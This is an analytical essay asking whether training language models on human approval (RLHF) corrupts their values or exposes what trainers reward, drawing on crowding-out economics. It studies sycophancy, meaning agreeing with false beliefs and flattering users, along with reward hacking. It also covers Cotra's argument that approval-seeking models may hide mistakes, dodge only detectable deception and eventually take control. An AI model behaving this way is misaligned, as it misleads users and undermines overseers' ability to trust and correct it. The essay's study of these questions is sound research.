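# Whether training on human approval corrupts a model's values or exposes its trainers' incentives

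## How models are trained on human approval, and what the two accounts claim

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people rate highly. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. RLHF made language models much more useful, but models trained this way also tend to tell people what they want to hear, by agreeing with false claims, praising weak work and occasionally misleading them.

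Explanations of this fault fall into two groups. On what can be called the corruption account, rewarding approval damages the model by displacing better dispositions that it had, or would have had, much as critics of performance pay think bonuses displace a public servant's wish to serve. On the exposure account, the model is undamaged and has accurately learned what the people around it reward, so anyone who dislikes the result should look at those people's incentives. A developer who believes the exposure account will try to fix the reward, while one who believes the corruption account has reason to doubt that a better reward would be enough.

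### From raw text to a reward

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but continuing a web page is different from answering a question well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes turning one such model, OpenAI's GPT-3, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

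They hired about 40 contractors and had them write good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of the contractors' own making. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 prompts. Next came comparisons. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, so that a single prompt yielded anywhere from 6 to 36 pairs in which one answer beat another. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to people's choices:

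chance that A beats B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ converts the difference r_A − r_B into the probability that a rater prefers A. That probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The training penalty for each pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer higher by 1 and 1.31 when it scores that answer lower by 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty until its rewards fit the raters' choices.

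This formula uses only differences in reward, so a high reward means only that an answer is better liked than the alternatives. The model will learn from the ranking even if all the answers are wrong, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. The formula also treats a population of hesitant raters the same as two firm camps of 73% and 27%. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the assumption that all preferences can be put on a numerical scale back through Bentham's utilitarianism. They advise treating a reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate picture of human values. Still, InstructGPT's raters had a good deal in common. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), and a reward model trained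 on the choices of four fifths of the raters predicted those of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters it was trained on.

The last stage is optimisation. The model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates anything at this point. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the aim is to maximise

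average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base policy)

The base policy is the model's distribution over answers before a given stage of reward training; for InstructGPT it was the model that had learned by imitation. The reward term pulls the new model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model has moved away. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers that the base policy would hardly ever have given. The number β sets the pressure: when it is small the model stays close to where it started, and when it is large the reward dominates. (Ouyang and colleagues put β in front of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

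*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language, already used such a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far. The reward model is trained only on the sort of answers that raters have seen. If the developer optimizes hard enough for its scores, the model may produce answers that score well but that no rater would like. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the trainers did not intend.

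The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they put helpfulness to the user first during training, whereas in the final evaluation they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They also wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Both admissions matter for the exposure account because they show that trainers knew from the beginning that they were rewarding something other than what they wanted.

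### Where approval enters training in 2026

RLHF in this classic form is one kind of approval training, meaning any training whose reward comes from people's approval, whether from paid raters' comparisons, users' thumbs-up or a model of either. Developers now combine it with other rewards. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. In automatically checked tasks, a program verifies the answer, for example by checking a sum or running tests on code. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and that this is among the parts of the pipeline companies disclose least about.

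Human judgement is still part of training, though. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) names both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and lists paid contractors and consenting users among the sources of data. The description of training in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) no longer mentions RLHF by name. It says the later stages aim for behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values it wants the model to have. But the same card says crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", so people are still choosing between answers. The card does not disclose how much their choices count towards the final reward.

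OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, from 2025, gives a comparable but older outline. Models first learn to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models, then undergo reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company also trains its models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that adding a signal from those clicks had weakened the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

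Users who click to rate an answer are judging a reply about their own beliefs, work or quarrels, whereas contractors usually rank answers to other people's questions. Lambert reports that John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT, asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies, given the risk of sycophancy.

AI feedback does not clearly avoid the problem either. If developers trained the judging model on human comparisons, people's approval still indirectly shapes the reward.

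### What counts as sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. AI researchers usually call a model sycophantic when it endorses or flatters a user against the facts or sound judgement, whether or not it has any such motive.

Even so, researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so overtly or subtly. The numbers below are counts of papers, and one paper can fall in several cells.

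| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: traits and abilities | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Adopts the user's moral or political stance (30) | Praises the user's ability or work without warrant (12) | Endorses the user's feelings whether or not they are warranted (11) |
| Subtle | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) | Picks evidence and framing that suit the user's leaning (16) | Defers, or quietly lowers its standards (1) | Leaves out feedback that might hurt (5) |

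Most of what researchers know therefore concerns models giving in on matters of fact, and it may not apply to the other cells. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether models yield to factual objections, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. The simpler reading is that the tests measure different behaviours and that a developer can train away one without changing the other, though one of the tests could be faulty.

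### Corruption and exposure

Both accounts concern a model's values, meaning stable tendencies, which persist in new situations, to favour some outcomes over others. This definition does not imply that a model is conscious or feels anything.

The simplest version of the corruption account starts with a model that has some tendency to answer truthfully after pretraining and imitation, or would acquire one under better training. Approval training then rewards the model for pleasing people, and a tendency to please replaces the truthful one. The analogy is to crowding out, in which paying a person for an act, or controlling it, weakens their own motive for doing it.

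According to the exposure account, raters, users and companies reward certain answers, the model becomes good at giving them, and the faults in its conduct are faults in what these people rewarded. The account doesn't assume that the model had good values before this training. Shapira and colleagues come close to this view when they compare reward models with automatic checkers. A checker that favours wrong answers has been badly specified, but a reward model is supposed to reflect people's preferences, so a systematic bias in it is "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". Lambert likewise treats sycophancy as one of the biases that raters pass on to a model.

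Both positions are pieced together, and no two rival schools defend them. Expert opinion doesn't settle much either. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 88.7% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic answers. A supporter of either account could agree with both statements. About 47 of the respondents had written papers in the review, so the survey largely reflects what the field already believes.

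### Five questions that can separate them

The corruption account, at least in its plain form, requires that the model had a better disposition before it was trained on human approval. The base policy should therefore correct users more often than the finished model does on the same prompts. The exposure account is compatible with a base policy that already flatters users, since people flatter each other in the text it learned from. However, a decline in corrections during training would fit both accounts, because raters who like agreement will increase it from any starting point.

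InstructGPT's results do not easily fit a simple version of the corruption account, in which training on approval makes an honest model less honest. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what the source contains, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. That comparison includes the imitation stage, so the improvement can't all be attributed to training on approval. Training on the reward also lowered scores on several reading and translation tests, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back in. Those tests measure skill rather than honesty, but the drop does show that reward training can have effects nobody intended. The version of the corruption account about dispositions a model *would have had* is harder to test, because it requires comparing the model with one that was trained differently.

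A sharper test is whether sycophancy follows the direction of the reward. The reward gap is the average reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief minus the average reward for answers that correct it. On the exposure account, sycophancy should rise where the gap is positive and fall where it is negative. On the corruption account, it should also rise where the gap is positive, so evidence from those cases alone cannot decide between the two. The more useful cases are those where raters reliably reward correction, because if training on approval does harm in itself, as crowding out suggests payment can, some damage should appear even there.

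The two accounts also differ on how far faults should spread. A corrupted model should behave worse in ways that nobody rewarded; flattery might bring deception or cheating with it. On the exposure account, faults should stay near the situations that earned the reward. "Near" is imprecise, though, because models generalise even without corruption. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow some instructions about code and in other languages, although its training data held very few of either. So finding that a model that learned to agree about history now agrees about medicine does little to distinguish the accounts. It would be real evidence for the corruption account if a model that learned to agree about politics began tampering with its own tests.

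Researchers can also keep the reward the same and change how the task is framed. In inoculation prompting, they ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model shows it less when nobody asks for it. The simplest version of the exposure account implies that reward alone determines what a model learns, so the wording of the prompt should make no difference. Crowding out is supposed to depend on what a payment means to the person who receives it, which suggests that the same reward could have different effects under different framings. But the exposure account can easily be amended to say that the model learns what earns reward *given the prompt*, so learning to flatter on request is different from learning to flatter unasked. A framing effect would therefore rule out the simplest version of the account but not the amended one.

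Finally, the two accounts differ on how widely changing the reward should repair the fault. On the exposure account, the repair should spread about as widely as the fault had. On the corruption account, it should be patchy, with the model behaving well wherever the new reward reaches and as before elsewhere. Both accounts predict better scores on the behaviour the new reward targets, so a company's report that its latest model does better on the test it trained for is weak evidence for either. Tests that played no part in the repair provide much stronger evidence.

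Both accounts could be partly right. A model could faithfully learn its raters' preference for agreement, as in the exposure account, and the habit could then spread to matters on which no rater had expressed a preference and persist after the reward for it ended. In that case, the exposure account would be right about where the fault came from, and the corruption account would be right about what it did to the model. The mixture could also vary by type of sycophancy. Agreement with a user's factual claims could be easy to reverse, for example, and deference to a user's feelings much harder.

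## The case that rewarding approval corrupts a model's values

The corruption account takes its main idea from research on paying people. In *The Gift Relationship*, the British social-policy scholar Richard Titmuss compared countries that paid blood donors with those that did not, and argued that buying blood discourages people from giving it. Singer (1973) sets out his evidence in *Altruism and Commerce*. In England and Wales, where donors were unpaid, donations rose by 31% between 1961 and 1967 and kept up with demand. Over the same years, collections fell at American blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors and rose at those that relied mainly on paid ones. In New York, voluntary community donations fell from 20% of the city's supply in 1956 to 1% in 1966.

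These figures can't show that payment caused the decline, since the countries differed in many other ways, and Singer concedes that nobody could run a controlled experiment. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a market in blood only adds an option, so it's unclear why people who want to give blood would stop. Singer replies that the market changes what the gift means, because once patients can buy blood, a donor no longer knows that a stranger's life may depend on his goodwill. Arrow also saw altruism as a scarce resource that society should use sparingly, while Singer thinks it's more like an ability that weakens if people rarely exercise it.

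Psychologists came to a similar idea through experiments. Edward Deci paid some students to work on an interesting puzzle and found that they played with it less in a later free period than students he hadn't paid. Deci called this the corruption effect, Mark Lepper and David Greene called it overjustification, and the economist Bruno Frey called it crowding out. Weibel, Rost and Osterloh treat these terms as equivalent in *Pay for Performance in the Public Sector*. Julian Le Grand, another scholar of British social policy, applied the idea to government, arguing that treating staff as knaves, who work only for themselves, may make knaves of people who had been knights.

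Frey (2017), in *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out*, says that pay backfires under identifiable conditions rather than always, and advises governments and charities to be very careful with it. Weibel and colleagues propose that performance pay gives people a new reason to do the work but also weakens, or "crowds out", the reason they already had. Output can go up or down depending on which effect is larger. Training could therefore improve a model's score on a rewarded behaviour while weakening the model's existing reasons for that behaviour. The damage would appear where the reward no longer applies.

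### What a model would have to lose

The most obvious objection to the corruption account is that a pretrained language model has no good values for approval to corrupt, unlike a public servant, who wants to serve before anyone introduces a bonus. A pretrained model will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a doctor's advice, and GPT-3 made things up about twice as often as InstructGPT, which was trained on human approval.

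The imitation stage offers the best candidate for the missing motive. A model that has learned from people's examples of good answers has something like a character, in that it mostly answers as a conscientious person would. If that tendency carries over to prompts the examples didn't cover, it is a value in the relevant sense, even if a weak one. Its artificial origin doesn't count against it, because public servants also get much of their ethos from training and colleagues.

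Alternatively, a supporter of the corruption account can concede that the model had no good values and argue that approval training prevented them from forming, just as a child with no settled character can still have a bad upbringing. This is the stronger reply, but supporters of the exposure account would also accept that a better reward would have produced a better model. To disagree with them, the supporter has to claim that approval is a bad way to teach values even when it rewards the right answers. On this view, a model rewarded for correcting users would learn to correct them because doing so wins approval, and would stop once it no longer did.

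Crowding-out theorists make much the same claim about public servants who are paid bonuses. Whether it is plausible for a model depends on how crowding out is supposed to work, and researchers have described four mechanisms in people.

### Four ways a reward can weaken a motive

People partly learn what they care about by looking back at what they did. Someone who gave blood last year may have forgotten how he felt but remember that he gave it. If nobody paid him, he can conclude that he cares about patients. If somebody did, he may have done it for the money. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turn this into a calculation. An unexpectedly generous act should raise an observer's estimate of the donor's public spirit, and the observer can be the donor himself, later on. In the simplest case, where love of money and public spirit vary independently, the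 weight that the observer should give the act is

weight = 1 / (1 + y²s²)

Here y is the rate of pay, and s is the spread of people's love of money divided by the spread of their public spirit. If the spreads are equal, the weight is 1 without pay, 1/2 when y is 1 and 1/5 when y is 2. People who like to think of themselves as kind therefore get less out of a paid good deed. Bénabou and Tirole show that if people care enough about seeing themselves as kind, total contributions fall over some range as pay rises. The donor's concern for patients doesn't change, though. Payment reduces only his satisfaction in seeing himself as generous, so even for people the theory describes a corrupted self-image more than corrupted values.

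In ordinary RLHF a model doesn't see its rewards or look back on its earlier answers, so it can't reason about itself in this way. But its training has a similar ambiguity. When raters reward a true answer, the reward may strengthen a tendency to be truthful or a tendency to please, since either could have produced the answer. The two tendencies lead to different answers only when the truth is unwelcome, and in those cases raters sometimes prefer the pleasing answer.

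The second mechanism is loss of autonomy. According to Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people need to feel that their actions are their own, and a reward that depends on performance makes them feel that someone else is in control. Deci also thought that rewards inform people about their competence, which can strengthen their motivation. *Crowding-in or crowding-out* (Corduneanu, Dudau and Kominis, 2020) uses the theory to work out when performance-related rewards might sustain public servants' motivation. Loss of autonomy is the hardest of the four mechanisms to apply to a language model, because it depends on a need for self-direction that has no obvious counterpart in one. A supporter could set feelings aside and argue that close control produces habits that suit only supervised conditions, but that argument concerns how varied the training was rather than autonomy.

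A reward can also carry a message. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, imagine a worker who is unsure how unpleasant a task will be and a payer who knows. Success is worth V to the worker, the payer adds a bonus b, and effort succeeds with probability θ. The worker takes the task if

θ(V + b) ≥ his estimate of the task's cost to him

A payer who knows that a task is unpleasant expects that the worker has picked up hints of this, perhaps from friends or from his first days on the job. She offers a large bonus because she fears he will refuse. If she knew the task was pleasant, she could offer less. The worker knows this, so he takes a large bonus as a sign that the task is worse than he thought. The bonus still gets more work out of him while it lasts, because she would offer less if less money got the same effort. But he keeps his lower opinion of the task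 after the bonus ends.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is certain, V is 10 and the worker estimates the cost at 8, so he would do the task without a bonus. The payer, who can't tell how keen he is, offers him a bonus of 5. The worker now estimates the cost at 13, but he still accepts because V plus the bonus is 15. The next time, there is no bonus, and he refuses because the cost he expects is more than V.

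This result holds only if the payer knows something that the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer a reward when the news is bad. If a company gives performance pay mainly to managers it trusts with a difficult project, the pay should raise their confidence. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge in their later paper that the argument suits child-rearing and education but not blood donation, the case Titmuss started with, because the payer there has no such private knowledge.

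The timing of a reward also matters. In Bénabou and Tirole's analysis, a bonus promised in advance can signal distrust, while an unpromised reward given afterward can show someone that he did well. In RLHF, the score comes after the answer, and nobody offers the model anything beforehand. By that reasoning, an approving score is more like praise than a bribe, and should do no harm. But the model could still learn something about its trainers from its rewards. If raters keep rewarding agreement, it may infer that they want a flatterer, and then flatter in ways that nobody scored. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the reward fixed and changing the wording of the task.

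Finally, pay can change who takes part, even if no individual changes. Titmuss thought that commercial blood banks attracted irregular donors, which made the supply harder to predict and led to waste. Bénabou and Tirole show how payment can draw in people who care more about money and drive away public-spirited people who no longer get credit for giving. Weibel and colleagues add that public agencies, which often pay less than private firms, depend on attracting people who value interesting work.

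Training selects among a model's answers rather than among applicants. After pretraining and imitation, a model can give either candid or flattering answers, and reinforcement learning makes whichever score well more common. If raters favour flattering answers, candid ones become rare. Of the mechanisms proposed for people, this one applies best to models because it requires neither feelings nor a self-image. But this is a problem for the corruption account, because the mechanism is also very close to the exposure account, in which raters chose the flattering answers and the model learned to give them.

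### Approval-seekers

The closest argument in writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is in Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021), though she doesn't mention crowding out. Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a child who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates, whom she calls saints, want to help. Sycophants want to please the child, and schemers have plans of their own. All of them will behave well at the interview. Developers are in the child's position because they choose between possible models by looking at behaviour.

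Cotra developed the point in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022). Human raters make some predictable mistakes. Suppose they misjudge 5 questions in 100 and prefer a comforting falsehood on those. A model that always tells the truth wins their approval 95 times, while one that works out what they will approve of wins it 100 times. Reinforcement learning will favour the second, even though the two behave identically on the 95 questions the raters judge correctly. Better checking reduces mistakes, but when raters catch and penalise a deception, the model may learn to avoid only the deceptions they can catch. Cotra feared that a sufficiently capable model of this kind would eventually take control from the people rating it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make a related case in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*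 (2022).

This argument avoids the objection that a model has no good values to corrupt. Training favors approval-seeking because it scores better, whether or not the model was honest to begin with. Like the exposure account, the argument starts with raters who reward the wrong thing. Cotra further claims that the model may learn to aim at approval in general, although the raters rewarded only particular answers.

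The model might instead learn a collection of habits, such as agreeing with users about politics and praising their poems. These would be unpleasant, but they would mostly be limited to the kinds of situations in which they had been rewarded. A model that aimed at approval would also hide its own mistakes if that kept people happy, even if no rater had ever rewarded hiding one. Cotra's argument doesn't establish which of these will happen. Aiming at approval earns more reward than a set of habits only if the model can predict what raters will approve of in unfamiliar cases, so the argument is more worrying for capable models than for weak ones. The argument also assumes that a model can come to pursue approval as a goal, and whether it can is a separate dispute.

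### Borrowed demotivation

A looser version of the corruption account circulates on internet forums. Human writing often describes people who lost interest in an activity once someone started paying them for it, and a model that learns from such writing may reproduce the pattern without having any motive of its own to lose. Commenters point to users who promise ChatGPT a tip for a good answer. If developers later train on those conversations, the model might learn to associate good work with a promised tip and lazy work with no tip. The evidence is anecdotal, chiefly a story that ChatGPT brought up an unpaid tip and said that broken promises made it hard to stay enthusiastic. Even if the commenters are right about tips, approval training may not have the same effect, because a tip is offered in the prompt and the reward in RLHF normally never appears there.

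In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested how far models imitate human motivation. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two rounds. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. They also did better work on those tasks, as judged by another language model, although the correlations were modest, between 0.33 and 0.41. Differences in ability may explain some of this, because a low rating for a task like counting to a billion, which was on the list, may predict poor work only because no chatbot can finish it.

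The researchers then put short messages before the tasks. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' stated motivation and made them more likely to choose the task. Telling them their effort would make no difference lowered their stated motivation and made their work worse. Encouraging messages had mixed effects on the work itself, though in every model except Llama 3.1, the threat of losing money raised effort and quality more than the promise of gaining it.

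These results give the forum theory some support. The models claimed to be highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. People in an accompanying survey expected such enthusiasm from humans but not from an AI, so the models were probably repeating what humans say about themselves. But the study doesn't test crowding out. Deci measured what students did after the payment stopped, while Nahum and colleagues ran their experiments in separate sessions and never withdrew a reward to see what followed. They also changed only the prompts, and they leave for later work whether approval training affects these patterns.

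Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) did withdraw a reward in *Value Internalization*, though from a much simpler learner. Their agent moved around a grid of 25 squares containing obstacles and one green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. The agent learned to go there. After 6,000 rounds, the researchers removed the caregiver and continued training, and the agent soon stopped going to the green square.

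A second agent also learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and used its predictions as an internal reward once the caregiver had gone. It kept going to the green square and coped well when the researchers increased the number of obstacles from one to five. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent whenever a second player reached the green square, which could happen only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. The agent with an internal reward again kept helping after the caregiver left. But when the researchers trained the internal reward on only a twelfth of the data, the agent reached the green square less often and went round in loops that earned it internal reward.

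Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this internal reward to the reward model in RLHF. The comparison gives the corruption account only limited support. The first agent abandoned the green square because it was still learning and was now penalized for every step, whereas a developer can stop training a language model before releasing it. The second agent acquired a lasting helpful habit from social reward alone, which resembles a good upbringing more than corruption.

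The researchers do raise one worry that resembles Cotra's. A caregiver might reward the agent for picking up the boulder, meaning to encourage help, and the agent might conclude that moving boulders was the goal. Similarly, raters might reward a model for pleasing them as a means to being useful, and the model could learn to treat pleasing them as the goal. But the experiment couldn't have produced crowding out. The agent had no liking for the green square before the caregiver arrived, and the researchers added the caregiver's reward to the agent's other rewards, so one reward could never change the value of another. Taking the caregiver's reward away would leave the agent with the rewards it had at the start.

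## The case that a model's faults expose what its trainers reward

Even if rewards add up, as they did for Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, an agent can neglect something it values because something else earns more reward. The management scholar Steven Kerr, in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995), argued that organisations constantly create this situation. He wrote that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or at least pretend to, often to the exclusion of everything else. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for publishing. A professor who neglects her students as a result may like teaching as much as she ever did. The editor who introduced the 1995 version summarised its lesson as "it's the reward system, stupid!" Supporters of the exposure account make the same diagnosis of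 language models' faults.

Kerr thought such reward systems foolish. Boettger and Greer replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can then be sensible to reward one while hoping for the other. OpenAI's researchers put helpfulness first when they trained InstructGPT and truthfulness first when they evaluated it. Kerr might call that folly, but by Boettger and Greer's reasoning a company with customers to satisfy could do it deliberately. The training would have been the same either way, so we can't tell from the model's faults which description fits the company.

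### Several tasks, one of them measured

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom expressed a similar idea mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a principal-agent problem, a principal has to decide how to pay an agent for work that she can only partly observe. Most earlier theories assumed that the agent had a single task, so a stronger incentive simply meant more effort, but Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled an agent with several tasks.

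Their opening example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters of the policy expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they can drill the basic skills the tests cover. Both could be right, since incentive pay affects how an agent divides his attention as well as how hard he works. Some teachers went further and cheated, which machine-learning researchers would call reward hacking. In 1989, newspapers reported that a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had passed her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

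In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner hires a builder. She can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not how courteous he is or how carefully he handles details. Suppose the job is worthless to her without some of that care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in their model, the best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Any bonus would draw all his attention to the deadline.

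The proof depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, and may even enjoy it up to a point. Economists had usually left this assumption out, which did no harm when the agent had one task. When he has several, a badly designed bonus can divert the effort he would have given freely. So Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent has something like a public servant's goodwill, and the bonus stops him from acting on it without weakening it.

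### The same conduct from different values

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A worker divides his effort between pleasing his client, p, and being accurate, a. The client pays him w for each unit of pleasing and nothing for accuracy, but he cares about accuracy for its own sake, and each unit of it is worth v to him. His effort costs him

(p² + a²)/2 + 0.5pa

The last term means that each kind of effort makes the other more tiring. He chooses p and a to make wp + va minus this cost as large as possible, and neither can fall below zero. When both are positive, the answer is

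p = (w − 0.5v)/0.75 and a = (v − 0.5w)/0.75

The table compares a worker whose care for accuracy stays at 1 with one whose care has dropped to 0.4.

| Reward for pleasing (w) | Pleasing, if v = 1 | Accuracy, if v = 1 | Pleasing, if v = 0.4 | Accuracy, if v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A reward of 0.5 has no effect on the first worker. At 1 he divides his effort equally, and at 2 he gives up on accuracy, although he cares about it as much as before. Suppose the crowding-out theorists are right and the payment itself has reduced his care to 0.4. At a reward of 2 he behaves the same way, so a client who watched him only at that reward could not tell whether his values had changed.

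The two workers behave differently when the reward falls. At a reward of 1, the one who still cares puts as much effort into accuracy as into pleasing, while the other puts none into accuracy. With no reward, the first goes back to an accuracy of 1 and the second only to 0.4. Bad behaviour under a reward therefore doesn't show whether someone's values have changed or survived, so pointing to the reward alone doesn't prove the exposure account.

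This test is harder to run on a language model. The worker knows when his bonus has ended and adjusts, but a released model usually receives no further reward and keeps the behavior it learned in training. Researchers have to examine situations the reward didn't cover, or retrain the model under a different reward and see which behaviors return.

The example also assumes that pleasing and accuracy compete. If they help each other, paying the worker to please can make him more accurate. When the last term of the cost becomes −0.5pa, the worker with v = 1 chooses an accuracy of 1.33 if nobody pays him and 2 if the reward for pleasing is 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly say that paying teachers for test scores becomes a better idea if drilling basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

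A language model's answer can't both endorse a false belief and correct it, so pleasing users conflicts with accuracy when they are wrong and would rather not hear it. On many other questions the two probably go together, because people like answers that are correct and to the point. That may be part of why InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. The same ratings could therefore make a model more accurate on most questions and less accurate on the ones where users are mistaken, and an average score over all questions might show only the improvement.

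### Whose preferences the reward records

Shapira and colleagues give the clearest statement of the exposure account for language models. They describe a systematic tilt in a learned reward as a result of the feedback it was trained on. Optimisation can amplify such a tilt, they argue, but doesn't create it, so its source must lie in the reward. They support this with tests on public reward models and a theorem about when training increases agreement with false beliefs. The theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a model optimised exactly, neither of which any developer has. In practice, part of a tilt could come from errors in fitting the reward model rather than from the raters' preferences.

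The raters' motives are also unclear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that one rater may choose the answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even though he knows it's wrong. Another may share the user's mistake and believe he is rewarding the truth. Both raters push the reward in the same direction, but only the first prefers comfort to accuracy. The second would choose differently if he knew the facts.

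Critics outside the technical literature have asked whose preferences models are trained on. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) dispute the common claim that RLHF aligns models with "human values". They argue that no set of values is both universal and detailed enough to train on, so developers always train on particular people's values. In their sociotechnical critique, the system includes the raters, their employers and their working conditions as well as the software.

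One complaint is that companies leave the decisive judgements to raters they hardly instruct. Anthropic researchers wrote of "helpful" and "harmless" in 2022 that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Raters without a standard may judge by whatever is easy to notice. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Training a model on such ratings would reward fluency and length much more than accuracy.

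Drawing on earlier research into data work, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that raters have an incentive to give the ratings they think their employers want, and that these employers are mostly American or at least Western. Recruiting raters in more countries might therefore add less variety than it seems to. Some raters also have reason to save time by passing the task to a language model, in which case the company pays for human preferences and gets another model's. So a fault in the trained model may come from a rater's guess about what the company wants, or from an earlier chatbot.

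InstructGPT's raters largely agreed, but that doesn't remove this worry, because they had all taken the same kind of job with the same company. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that people who do this work have the equipment and skills for it, and often need the money badly enough to accept insecure conditions. People in other circumstances might rate differently. Values also change, so a model trained on one set of ratings preserves what some people thought, or thought they should say, in a particular year.

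The critique undermines the claim that RLHF captures humanity's values, but it explains sycophancy less well. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues ran no experiment, and they don't show that a more representative set of raters would like flattery less. If most people enjoy being told they are right, better sampling would only measure that preference more accurately.

They also note that going along with the user is sometimes right, as when a novelist asks for a chapter that follows her own plot, and they doubt that a general-purpose model can reliably tell such cases from those where it should object. If they are right, raters could reward agreement only where it was appropriate and still get a model that agreed too much elsewhere. That fault would come from how the model generalised, so it would be unfair to say that it exposed what the raters wanted.

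### What trainers want and what they can measure

People who say that a model "exposes" its trainers usually mean either that the trainers want flattery, perhaps because flattered users return, or that the trainers want accuracy but can measure only approval. The same sycophantic model could result in either case.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes the view that a model's faults expose what its trainers reward. The paper compares a reward function to an employment contract, which never covers everything that might happen, and concludes that rewards usually differ from what people value "unintentionally and unavoidably". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer. Nobody can list every pair, and it is hard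 to turn human values into a number even for one.

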